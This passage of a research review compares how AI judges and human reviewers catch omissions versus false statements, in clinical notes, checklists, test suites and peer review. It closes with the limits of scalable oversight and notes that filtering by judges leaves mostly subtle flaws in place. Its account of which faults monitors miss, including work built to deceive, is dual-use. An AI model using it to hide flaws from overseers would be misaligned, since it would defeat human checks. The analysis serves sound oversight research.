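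The prompt can also affect how many errors a model reports. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that both studies of natural errors used prompts written specifically to extract errors, which measures what a model can find rather than what a normal review would report. On the astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9% of the planted errors when Zubeldia and colleagues simply asked for a referee report, and 37.3% when they gave detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 caught about 60% either way, so a strong reviewer may need less direction.

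Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so every average in these studies is a limited guide to how many errors a reviewer would catch in practice. A reviewer that catches 90% of contradictions and 20% of design flaws would catch 83% of all errors if nine-tenths were contradictions and the rest were design flaws, but only 27% if those proportions were reversed.

Litvak suggests a way to estimate the true mix. If AI reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, researchers could assume that real papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as the reviewers find. This requires planted and natural errors of the same type to be equally hard to find. The method also fails for errors that no system catches, as Litvak acknowledges, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. The seven errors that every system missed in his test were all omissions, so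 the method could not estimate how common such omissions are.

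## Whether checklists turn missing content into something a judge can check

Judges are much better at answering questions about a named item than at noticing an omission without being told what to look for, as in the audit of climate-policy studies. A checklist might therefore help a judge find omissions by naming the items to check. For example, the clindamycin note contains no faulty sentence, but a judge can give a definite answer to "Does the note record an allergy to clindamycin?"

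### From transcript to flag

Fox and colleagues built a system that writes its own checklist for each consultation. It works in four steps.

1. A model reads the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 on average. It never sees the note, so gaps in the note cannot influence the list. For the running example, the list includes the clindamycin allergy.
2. Another call removes duplicates and unsupported facts, which leaves about 38, and grades each one as critical, supporting or peripheral. A drug allergy would normally be critical.
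3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there in full, in part or not at all. The system then takes a second look at every fact marked absent. In the altered note, the allergy is absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and the flag names that fact.

The system flagged the missing allergy, which the best single-prompt judge had passed three times.

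Fox and colleagues set aside 131 pairs of notes with omissions for a final test. On these pairs, a simpler version of the system that skips the grading had a paired discrimination of 0.786, while the best single-prompt judge scored between 0.531 and 0.649 in three runs. The graded version scored slightly lower than the simpler one, at 0.762, but only the graded version can apply the rule about critical facts. On single notes from the full benchmark, it flagged 72 of the 293 notes with omissions (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 sound ones (2.7%). It caught 39.7% of the critical omissions.

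A single prompt can do something similar. The automatically optimised prompt from the experiments on reasoning tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. When the judge was allowed to reason, it gave most sound notes 10 out of 10, so Fox and colleagues flagged every note that scored lower. With a majority vote over three runs, this caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and flagged 6.2% of sound ones.

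| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-prompt judge, no reasoning | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.634 | 0.939 |
| Fact list with separate checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.795 | 0.661 |
| One prompt that lists and checks, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.670 | 0.978 |

If 100 of every 1,000 notes had an omission, the separate checks would catch about 25 of them and raise 24 false alarms, so about half of their flags would be right. The single prompt would catch 37 and raise 56 false alarms. The best ordinary judge would catch 8 and raise about 58 false alarms.

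The single prompt is also cheaper, at 4.6 cents per run against 45 cents for the full system. But it flags a problem only by giving a score below 10, so a clinician would have to reread the whole note to find it. It is unclear how much the instruction to list facts contributes, because a plain prompt with the same reasoning budget had almost the same paired discrimination on the final test. The simple flagging rule depends on sound notes getting a perfect 10, and Fox and colleagues did not check whether the plain prompt would also give them that score.

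The separate checks are worse at finding commission errors because they measure how much of the transcript the note covers, and adding a false statement to the note does not reduce its coverage. Anyone using this method would need another judge to look for false statements.

### Why the list alone is not enough

To find out what produced the improvement, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary single-prompt judge the finished list of facts but still asked it for one overall score. Its paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. With a separate verdict on each fact, the figure was 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the total gain, and the separate verdicts account for the rest.

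This split is approximate because the judge with the list ran only once, and its list had been through the audit while the other list had not. The list may have helped so little by itself because the judge gave each of the 198 notes in the test one of just four scores, so its answer mostly left out whatever it had detected about individual facts.

The list also has to be reasonably complete. A judge that wrote a checklist of about 25 items for each consultation scored only 0.647 on omissions, while a method modelled on the open-source evaluation library RAGAS listed about 62 facts and scored 0.817. But on the pairs set aside for the final test, that method scored about the same as the simple system, which listed 39 facts (0.801 against 0.786), so a longer list stops helping at some point.

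Averaging the verdicts loses much of the benefit. A note that lacks only the allergy from a list of 38 facts still covers 97.4% of them, while a sound note that leaves out three minor details scores lower, at 92.1%. In the final test, sound notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with omissions 92.9%, a difference of less than one fact. When Fox and colleagues set a cutoff on average coverage that flagged 2.1% of sound notes, it caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

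They devised that rule after seeing the final test results. It still caught 27.8% of the 162 notes with omissions that they had not used to devise it.

The rule depends heavily on how facts are graded. When Fox and colleagues extended it to supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7%, because good notes leave out many such facts. The grades are also debatable. A physician on the research team reviewed ten facts that had triggered flags and at first called only one critical, but called six critical after reconsidering them in context. All ten were clinically important, so the question was how serious each omission was.

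### Whether the method only retraces the benchmark

One objection to these results is that the system may do well because it repeats the steps that Fox and colleagues used to build the benchmark. Both began by listing facts from each transcript and used the same model to do it.

They reply that the RAGAS-style method did equally well with different prompts and a different model writing the list, and that their listing step, run without access to the answers, recovered nearly all the facts that people had written out for other consultations. They also gave the physician ten notes on which the system and the best single-prompt judge disagreed, without revealing which had reached which verdict. The physician agreed with the system on all ten.

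The RAGAS-style result rules out a chance match between particular prompts or models. The broader objection remains, because that method also lists facts from the transcript, and the benchmark counts the deletion of any fact on its own list as an omission. The physician's verdicts are better evidence that the omissions mattered, but there were only ten, and the physician had helped design the study.

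Real notes provide a stronger test because nobody had deleted anything from them. Fox and colleagues ran the methods on 261 notes from their audit of commercial products, including 87 with an omission that a panel of models had verified. The separate checks flagged 45 of those 87 notes (51.7%), and in 34 of the 45 they identified the same missing fact as the panel. This much agreement is hard to attribute to how the benchmark was built, although a program judged the matches by comparing wording.

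Both methods raised far more false alarms on real notes. The separate checks flagged 22.4% of the notes the panel had cleared, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags may be right, since the panel could have missed omissions. With a new cutoff, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the cleared ones. The best ordinary judge caught 29.9% and flagged 9.8%. The single prompt was still better, but its advantage was much smaller than on the benchmark.

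Neither method could detect that a fact was missing from its section when the note repeated it elsewhere. For example, if the allergy is missing from the allergies section but appears in the plan as the reason to avoid clindamycin, the correct answer to the checklist question "Does the note record the allergy?" is still yes. In the 57 notes of this kind, the separate checks flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4, about the rate at which it flagged sound notes. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately. The checklist would then have to specify where each fact belongs.

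### How reliably judges answer each item

Even with a perfect checklist, the judge has to answer each item correctly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tests this with RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 examples, each pairing a piece of AI work with one requirement and a human label for whether the work meets it. The work consists of research reports, averaging about 7,000 tokens, and records of coding agents' actions, averaging about 49,000.

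The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, close to the human annotators' average of 94.5% against the final labels. The best judge of coding agents, GPT-5.4, had 89.4%, close to the annotators' 90.5%.

The study does not report separate results for met and unmet requirements, but balanced accuracy limits how bad either can be. If M is the share of met requirements that a judge rejects and U is the share of unmet ones that it accepts, then

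M + U = 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy).

For research reports, the best judge's two error rates add up to 10.6%, so it caught at least 89.4% of unmet requirements, averaged across the benchmark's four categories. For coding agents, the best judge's error rates add up to 21.2%, so it caught at least 78.8%. The coding figure is less certain because only 145 of the 843 coding requirements were unmet.

Even these lower limits are far above the detection rates for omissions when nobody names the missing item. The comparison is loose because work can fail a requirement by including something wrong as well as by leaving something out. The researchers also removed vague requirements and those that combined several conditions, so the scores apply to well-written checklists.

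Judges can still miss an omission that the checklist names. One checklist item required a table row about one study to include the study's title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. The researchers call this error "partial satisfaction". They also found the opposite error, in which judges added conditions that were not in the requirement.

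The three leading judges mostly made different mistakes. On average, two of them shared 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding. In the programming study, by contrast, all 14 judges missed the same quarter of the invalid feedback. Judges' mistakes may overlap less when each judge has to answer a specific question, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

Asking a judge several checklist questions at once can undo much of the benefit. When one prompt contained four or five requirements for a coding agent, all six models tested did worse, often by more than ten percentage points. For research reports, the effect was small and mixed. A long record makes it harder to find evidence for several answers at once, so a checklist for work that produces one probably needs a separate call for each item, which is expensive.

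#### Items that describe faults

A checklist can also name things an answer should not contain. For *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote 12,337 scoring items for 649 questions about Chinese law. Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer loses points when it matches an item that describes a fault.

A single checklist can expose both false statements and missing ones. In one example, a mechanic is keeping a car until the owner pays for repairs, and two other creditors also have claims on it. The mechanic's claim comes first. One checklist item deducts points if the answer ranks the mechanic behind the other creditors. The answer got the order right, so it lost nothing. But it earned no points on three items that required citing particular articles of the Civil Code, because it cited none of them.

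The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of items. Its kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.589 out of a possible 1. These figures combine items that describe faults with items that describe good features, so they cannot show whether the fault items are harder for judges.

Judges may perform differently when checking that something is present than when checking that it is absent. One passage is enough to prove that a note records an allergy, but no single passage can prove that a long record never breaks a rule. In an example based on a RuVerBench item, a judge had to decide whether an assistant avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refused to share a secret key but explained that a hidden rule prohibited it. The judge approved because of the refusal and overlooked the disclosure. Researchers could test for a difference by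 wording the same requirement as a merit and as a fault, then comparing the judge's errors. Because "yes" to an item that describes a fault counts against the work, this would also show whether a judge that approves too much is lenient or just tends to answer "yes".

### Who writes the list

Experts can write good checklists, but their work is expensive. The legal benchmark cost about $154,000 to annotate, with three experts working on each question. Most automated systems would have a model write the checklist instead, which could bring back the original problem, because the model may not notice when the checklist is missing an item.

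In their study of answer keys, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models were much better at judging single items than at listing all the items that fit a rule. The models were almost perfect at deciding whether a number was even, prime or greater than 50, with F1 scores of 0.94 to 1.00. When asked to list every number in a set that fit the rule, they scored only 0.66 to 0.79. When two of these models critiqued answer keys, they also caught planted errors six to seven times as often as deletions.

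Several simple remedies helped only partly. In the word version of the task, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.396 when it wrote a list, 0.528 when it marked every word as fitting or not in a single answer, and 0.761 when it judged the words one at a time. Separate questions therefore helped here, as they did for clinical notes. Chen and colleagues also had models write ten lists and merge them, but the merged lists contained at most 55% of the acceptable words, and the models were poor at removing wrong words.

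The models did much better, scoring between 0.98 and 1.00, when they had to write a short program that tests whether a word fits instead of listing the words. But the prompt had already stated the rule for which words fit, and clinical notes have no such rule.

#### Tests that reject correct code

A test suite is a checklist for programs. It runs a program on chosen inputs and compares each output with the expected one. Chen and colleagues had models write suites for 164 programming problems, then ran the suites on 1,560 correct programs and 904 faulty ones. Suites written by Qwen2.5 models rejected 94 to 98% of the faulty programs but accepted only 19 to 42% of the correct ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 without reasoning did little better, and their suites accepted 36% and 44% of the correct programs.

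Most of these test suites were wrong rather than incomplete. In one batch of 164, 15 crashed, while 115 ran properly but rejected a program known to be correct because the model had worked out the wrong expected outputs.

This suggests a safeguard that takes little effort: run each suite on a program known to be correct, and discard the suite if it rejects that program. For the Qwen2.5 models, suites rejected 58 to 81% of other correct programs before this check and at most about 5% after it. The suites that passed still rejected 83 to 92% of faulty programs, but only 20 to 39% of suites passed. The check worked less well for Mistral 7B, a weaker model. Only 5% of its suites passed, and a quarter of those accepted every program.

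Chen and colleagues then repaired the suites that failed by keeping the model's inputs and replacing each wrong expected output with the output of the known-correct program. For example, if a test expects a function that doubles numbers to return 7 for an input of 3, the repair changes the 7 to 6. The share of usable suites from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 20.7% to 69.0%. The repaired suites rejected 3.6% of correct programs and 94.6% of faulty ones, so the model had chosen good inputs and its errors were mostly in the expected outputs.

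The repair could not fix suites that tested for requirements absent from the problem, such as an error message for inputs the problem never mentioned. The repaired suites were also less accurate on programs written by other model families, rejecting 7.5% of the correct ones. Both the probe and the repair need a correct program to start with, which is often what the user is trying to get.

The same probe would work for a clinical checklist. The RAGAS-style list of 62 facts would fail it, because its standard rule flags a note for any fact not fully covered, and that rule flagged 98.7% of sound notes. But the probe can only show that a checklist is too strict. If a checklist doesn't mention allergies, a sound note will pass it, and so will the note that omits the clindamycin allergy.

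#### Searching for missing items

One way to find gaps in a checklist is to look for bad work that passes it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when writing scoring checklists for open-ended questions. A model deliberately writes a poor answer that the current checklist might accept. A reviewer that sees only the question and the answer names the defects, and the system adds any that the checklist does not cover. Another model then writes an answer meant to satisfy every item, and a reviewer names what the answer still lacks.

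Tkachenko and colleagues measured a list's quality by using it to rank answers from eight models and comparing the ranking with one from an expert's list. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows the average correlation over four benchmarks after each step.

| Step | Correlation with experts' rankings |
|---|---|
| One draft | 0.359 |
| Choose the best of five drafts | 0.364 |
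| Add items from the other drafts | 0.362 |
| Add any explicit requirement of the question not yet covered | 0.362 |
| Add defects found in deliberately poor answers | 0.388 |
| Add what is missing from answers meant to pass | 0.395 |
| Remove misleading items | 0.408 |

Merging the drafts did not help, just as merging ten lists of words had helped little. Most of the improvement came from examining poor answers. A second round of additions and removals raised the correlation to 0.428. This was higher than for any other automatic method tested, but still only moderate agreement. Some disagreement is inevitable because two experts would also write different lists.

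The search for missing content added only 0.007. It requires a reviewer to notice what an answer lacks without using a list, which is the task the checklist was supposed to replace. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review and improve the generated lists, which would require an expert to notice what is missing from a list of about 27 items.

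## Whether human reviewers show the same asymmetry

Asking an expert to complete a model's checklist helps only if people notice missing items better than models do. If people have the same trouble, the asymmetry comes from reviewing itself, and a human reviewer will tend to miss the same omissions as a model judge. Psychologists have described several related human weaknesses, but there is little direct evidence on how well human reviewers find each kind of flaw.

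### Three findings from psychology

The feature-positive effect is the tendency to learn more easily from a cue that is present than from one that is absent. Jenkins and Sainsbury demonstrated it in pigeons (1969, 1970). The birds saw two displays that were identical except for one small mark. For some birds, pecking earned food only when the mark was there, and they learned to peck at that display and ignore the other. For the rest, pecking earned food only when the mark was missing, and most kept pecking at both. Newman, Wolff and Hearst found a similar effect in human adults (*The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects*, 1980).

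Both groups of pigeons had the same information, as does a model in AbsenceBench whether it is looking for missing or added lines. Trouble noticing what is missing is therefore not unique to language models. But the pigeons were learning a rule from rewards, while a clinician already knows that allergies belong in a note. The effect probably matters more for trainee reviewers, who might learn to spot a recurring false phrase in examples of bad notes sooner than a recurring omission.

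In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) used the term "positive test strategy" for choosing to test an idea on cases where it predicts a "yes". Their best-known example is an experiment Wason published in 1960. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and they proposed other triples to work out the rule. A student who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so such tests could never expose the mistake. Only 6 of the 29 found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

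Klayman and Ha argued that this strategy is often sensible, because it exposes a guess that is too broad. But it can't expose a guess that is too narrow, as the students' guesses were. Similarly, checking a note line by line can expose false statements, but to find missing facts, the reviewer has to start from the transcript.

On this account, people miss omissions because of where they start, and telling them to start from the transcript should help. But Wason's students had no transcript, so his experiment does not show how reviewers behave when they have one.

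Work on omission neglect is closer to the problem of reviewing a checklist. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked what share of failures belonged under each heading. One group saw the full diagram, which had six named headings and one for "all other problems". Another saw a version without the headings for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes then belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but the second group put it at 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

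An expert who reviews a tidy list of 27 requirements could easily make this mistake too. But Fischhoff and colleagues did not plant any wrong headings, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people would have noticed those more easily. None of these experiments compares omissions with errors of commission in a finished piece of work.

### Physicians checking AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues came closer to that comparison in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

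- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that just one of the physicians, who came from 13 clinical sites, corrected all four drafts. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians (65 to 75%) failed to deal adequately with each error.

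Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. They take this as a sign that the asymmetry is specific to machine judges, though they call the comparison only indicative. The table compares the physicians with two of the paper's machine judges, which used the same prompt and flagged 5.7% and 2.1% of sound notes.

| Reviewer | Work reviewed | Commission errors caught | Omissions caught |
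|---|---|---|---|
| 20 physicians | AI-drafted messages | about a quarter to a third | about a quarter to a third |
| GPT-family judge, no reasoning | Clinical notes | 58.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemini-family judge, minimal reasoning | Clinical notes | 90.9% | 19.9% |

The physicians' rates are similar because they missed most errors of both kinds. The Gemini-family judge caught nearly as large a share of the omissions and a far larger share of the commission errors. Even if only AI judges show the asymmetry, these figures give little reason to expect people to catch what a judge misses.

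The study is also very small. If two of the four errors count as omissions and two as objective errors, the physicians had 40 chances to catch each kind, and the study could easily have missed a true difference of about 20 percentage points. The judges' gaps were much larger, at 54 and 71 points, so the result is still some evidence against a human gap of that size.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the omissions were of a different type. Fox and colleagues deleted a fact from a note and left everything else true. The ketoacidosis draft left out an urgent warning, but it also gave a wrong explanation of the child's symptoms. A physician could catch that error without noticing that the warning was missing.

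Inattention could also have hidden a difference. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. Someone who barely reads a draft will miss both kinds of error equally often, which makes the two miss rates more similar. In a later survey, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and Biro and colleagues suspected that a run of mostly sound drafts had made them less vigilant. Some of the misses may therefore reflect a high threshold for making corrections rather than a poor ability to tell faulty drafts from sound ones. Separating the two would require knowing how often the physicians made needless corrections to the 14 sound drafts.

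Giving people an AI assistant doesn't necessarily help them find errors. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes an experiment by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. Where the AI was wrong, people caught 36.7% of the mistakes alone and 20.6% with an assistant. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% alone, 61.7% with one assistant and 64.5% with another), because assisted people did better where the AI was right. The figures do not separate omissions from other errors, but they suggest that a person who sees an AI judge's verdict before reading the work may not provide an independent check.

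### Human and AI peer reviews

A much larger comparison, King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), seems to show that AI reviewers are simply better than people. It used 124 draft papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to advise authors before they submit to a journal. The human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality.

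Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, in one condition with only the human reviewers' instructions and in another with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with the human one in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's overall choice between the two reviews | AI review preferred in 132 of 134 pairs |
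| GPT-5.5's choice in each of seven areas, such as methods, framing and weaknesses | AI review ahead in at least 87% of pairs in every area |
| GPT-5.5's ratings from 0 to 10 | AI reviews higher overall and in every area |
| Blind choices by three former journal editors | AI review preferred in 26 of 30 |
| Assessments of reviewers' claims that found the claim incorrect | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) for AI, 152 of 956 (15.9%) for people |

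None of these measures counts known flaws that a reviewer missed. The rankings and ratings record which review seemed better. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the check on claims counted a claim as wrong when the manuscript contained evidence against it. This check measures only incorrect claims, so a review that made ten correct minor points and overlooked a fatal confound would have no errors under it.

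"Weaknesses" was one of the seven areas, so GPT-5.5 did compare how well the reviews criticised each paper. But it had no independent list of the paper's flaws, and a flaw that neither review mentioned could not affect the result. The editors were in much the same position because they had not read the manuscripts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the AI review still won at least 132 pairs when GPT-5.5 also received the full manuscript. That rules out some worries about unfounded criticism. But GPT-5.5 would still have had to find a flaw itself to penalise a review for overlooking it.

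King and Worthington addressed the more obvious objections. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the comparison included only reviews of similar length, and when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) relays other criticisms, including that a model had generated the areas of comparison and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Dolan says the seven areas were rapidPeer's own and the model decided only which ones applied to each paper. Even with different areas, the study would still lack a list of the papers' flaws.

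Earlier comparisons disagree about whether human or AI reviews are better. King and Worthington cite two of them. In a comparison covering 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. AI reviews can also be better overall and still miss points that a person would have made, as happened with the eight-model panels described earlier.

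A test with planted errors would provide the missing count. If paid experts reviewed the psychology papers in which Litvak planted errors, researchers could see whether the experts caught any of the seven omissions that every AI system missed.

### The same flaws for people and models

Seven omissions are too few to settle whether people share the asymmetry. A larger experiment could use the clinical transcripts and notes that Fox and colleagues released. Researchers would delete or alter the same facts, as in the proposed test of successive models. Clinicians and current models would review the same notes under the same instructions, and no clinician would see two versions of one note.

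Most of the notes should be sound, as they would be in practice. Suppose one in ten has an omission and one in ten a commission error. The researchers would then need about 1,000 readings, including about 100 of each kind of flaw, to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference between the rates at which people catch the two kinds. Fifty clinicians could each read 20 notes, though the study should be somewhat larger because one clinician's readings are not independent.

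Each reviewer would rate how suspect the note is and name the fault. The ratings would let the researchers compare people and models at the same false-alarm rate, and the named faults would show whether a correct flag was luck. The researchers could also ask half of the clinicians to list the transcript's important facts before opening the note. If people miss omissions mainly because they start from the note, this group should catch many more omissions than the other half.

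The deleted facts would have to matter, which is hard to establish. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same details without a rubric, their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, agreement between two models from different families was 0.66. A clinician who had no part in the study later applied the rubric to 12 findings from real notes. The clinician's grade matched the original in 9 cases and was one step away in the other 3.

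The asymmetry would be specific to models if people caught both kinds of flaw about equally often, but a feature of reviewing in general if people lagged on omissions by a similar amount. Whether people can catch what models miss also depends on how much their missed omissions overlap. Suppose a model catches 37% of omissions and a clinician catches 30%. Together they would catch about 56% if their misses were unrelated, but only 37% if the clinician caught nothing the model had missed.

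## What the asymmetry means for overseeing AI work with subtle faults

If AI judges and human reviewers both miss omissions and plausible errors, supervision that relies on them will leave many of those faults in place. Most methods of scalable oversight, meaning supervision of AI work that people cannot fully check unaided, depend on the idea that judging work is easier than producing it.

### Is judging easier than producing?

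In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. His example closest to research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

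Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree because both overlooked the same flaw, and the 77% figure does not show how often that happens.

In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but can much more easily check a possible bug that a model points out. Paul Christiano, who helped develop several methods of scalable oversight, similarly accepts that it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but argues that it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. An overseer with good AI critics would mostly have to confirm such reports.

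In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) thinks checking is much harder than this suggests. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he had never noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects the same problem when people delegate research to AI, because they don't fully know what they want or what to look for.

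Defenders of the principle fairly reply that this argument shows that checking can be hard, but not that producing is easier. Someone who can't tell a good refrigerator from a mediocre one would do even worse at building one. But an overseer deciding whether to act on a piece of work needs to know whether it is sound. If she can't tell, it doesn't help her that doing the work herself would have been even harder.

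Producing work is sometimes easier than judging it. A programmer can easily write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Christiano answers that the overseer can send back any program she can't follow and ask for a clearer one. Leike similarly says that people should discard AI research they can't rigorously evaluate.

That policy works if the overseer knows when she has failed to evaluate something, but with subtle flaws and omissions she often doesn't. The clinical note that omitted the clindamycin allergy was short and clear, and nothing in it would have prompted a reader to send it back.

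An example in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* shows the same limit. Writing the code for a site like Instagram takes a team years, while checking that the site works is quick. But the quick check covers only what a visitor can try, so it would not reveal a security hole or a missing backup system.

Leike also discusses exceptions. Buyers can't easily test nutritional supplements, so the market is often full of poor products. If overseers can't safely run code because it might be malicious, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work.

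### What models recognise and what they can explain

An AI critic can help only if it reports to people the flaws it detects. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, to judge whether a summary had a flaw, and to write critiques of summaries.

In one experiment, people wrote some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and other people reviewed them for faults. The reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques from a model. Aided reviewers made more complaints, including more invalid ones, but the writers of the flawed summaries judged a similar share valid: 71%, compared with 73% for unaided reviewers.

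Most of the model's critiques pointed out omissions in a summary. For example, one summary said a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. Models could therefore identify some omissions even in 2022.

This doesn't show that they were good at finding omissions. Every summary leaves things out, so a critic can always point to something missing, and Saunders and colleagues considered some of the critiques unimportant. The researchers had no full list of what each summary should have contained and did not report separate detection rates for omissions and false statements.

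The researchers also measured whether models recognise flaws they don't explain. For each question, a model wrote two answers, and the researchers chose between them using one of two methods. They compared both methods with taking a single answer.

| Ability | How the researchers chose an answer |
|---|---|
| Producing | Take one answer as it comes |
| Recognising flaws | Take whichever answer the model rates as less likely to be flawed |
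| Explaining flaws | Have the model criticise both, and take the answer with the less serious valid criticism, as judged by a person |

One way to score these abilities is to compare the chosen answer with the first one the model wrote, counting a tie as half a win. Choosing at random scores 0.5. Perfect choices would select the first answer half the time, which is a tie, and the second answer the other half, which is a win, so the maximum score is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

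If a model scores higher at recognising flaws than at explaining them, it has information about flaws that its critiques don't convey. This gap appeared on the summaries, where it stayed about the same as models got larger, and on a logic task. On addition and reading comprehension, models scored higher at explaining. Explaining can score higher because a person checks the critiques, so a model can suggest a fault it is unsure about and let the person decide.

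Hidden knowledge about flaws may not explain the whole gap on summaries. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could recognise a careless writer's style and rate the answer badly without finding anything wrong with it. Their human reviewers also missed flaws, which makes all three scores less reliable.

Leike later called the gap surprisingly small. He said his team had struggled to produce a clear example of it in simple tasks or in code, though he worried that it did not shrink as models got larger.

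The more recent studies described earlier show that the gap varies by task. Judges that correctly flagged faulty circuit designs nearly always named the real fault, while judges of proofs and of incomplete medical answers more often gave reasons that did not match the experts' reasons. In those cases, the judges may have been right by luck rather than detecting a flaw but failing to describe it.

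Better explanations would probably help only a little with omissions. The best single-prompt judge of clinical notes could barely tell notes with omissions from sound ones, so it had little unreported knowledge to explain. Training a model to report everything it notices is more promising for errors that it already detects but doesn't mention.

### What filtering leaves behind

A judge that catches visible flaws more often than subtle ones still removes many faults, but a larger share of the faults that remain are subtle. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 pieces of work, of which 800 are sound, 100 have a visible flaw and 100 have a subtle one. The judge catches 90% of the visible flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound work.

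| | Produced | Accepted | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 | 760 | 80% | 88.4% |
| Visibly flawed | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.2% |
| Subtly flawed | 100 | 90 | 10% | 10.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 100% | 100% |

The filter cuts the share of flawed work from 20% to 11.6%, but the share with subtle flaws rises slightly, from 10% to 10.5%. Subtle flaws make up 90% of the remaining faults, up from half.

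The subtle share rises because the judge rejects subtly flawed work less often than it rejects work in general. If s is the share of work with subtle flaws, D is the judge's detection rate for those flaws and R is the share of all work it rejects, the share after filtering is

s(1 − D) / (1 − R).

In this case, the share of accepted work with subtle flaws is 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.86, or about 0.105. If the system replaces rejected work until it has 1,000 accepted pieces, about 105 will have subtle flaws, compared with 100 without filtering.

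A second pass does little to fix this. Even if the judge's mistakes on the second pass were independent of those on the first, the judge would reject only 9 of the 90 subtly flawed works, along with 9 of the 10 visibly flawed ones and 38 sound ones. The share of accepted work with subtle flaws would fall only to 10.1%, and almost 99% of the remaining faults would be subtle. Judges tend to repeat their mistakes, so a real second pass would probably catch even fewer flawed works.

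The filter can also make people overconfident. Before filtering, subtle and visible flaws were equally common. Someone who spot-checks the accepted work and finds visible flaws in 1.2% of it might assume subtle flaws are just as rare, when they are nine times as common.

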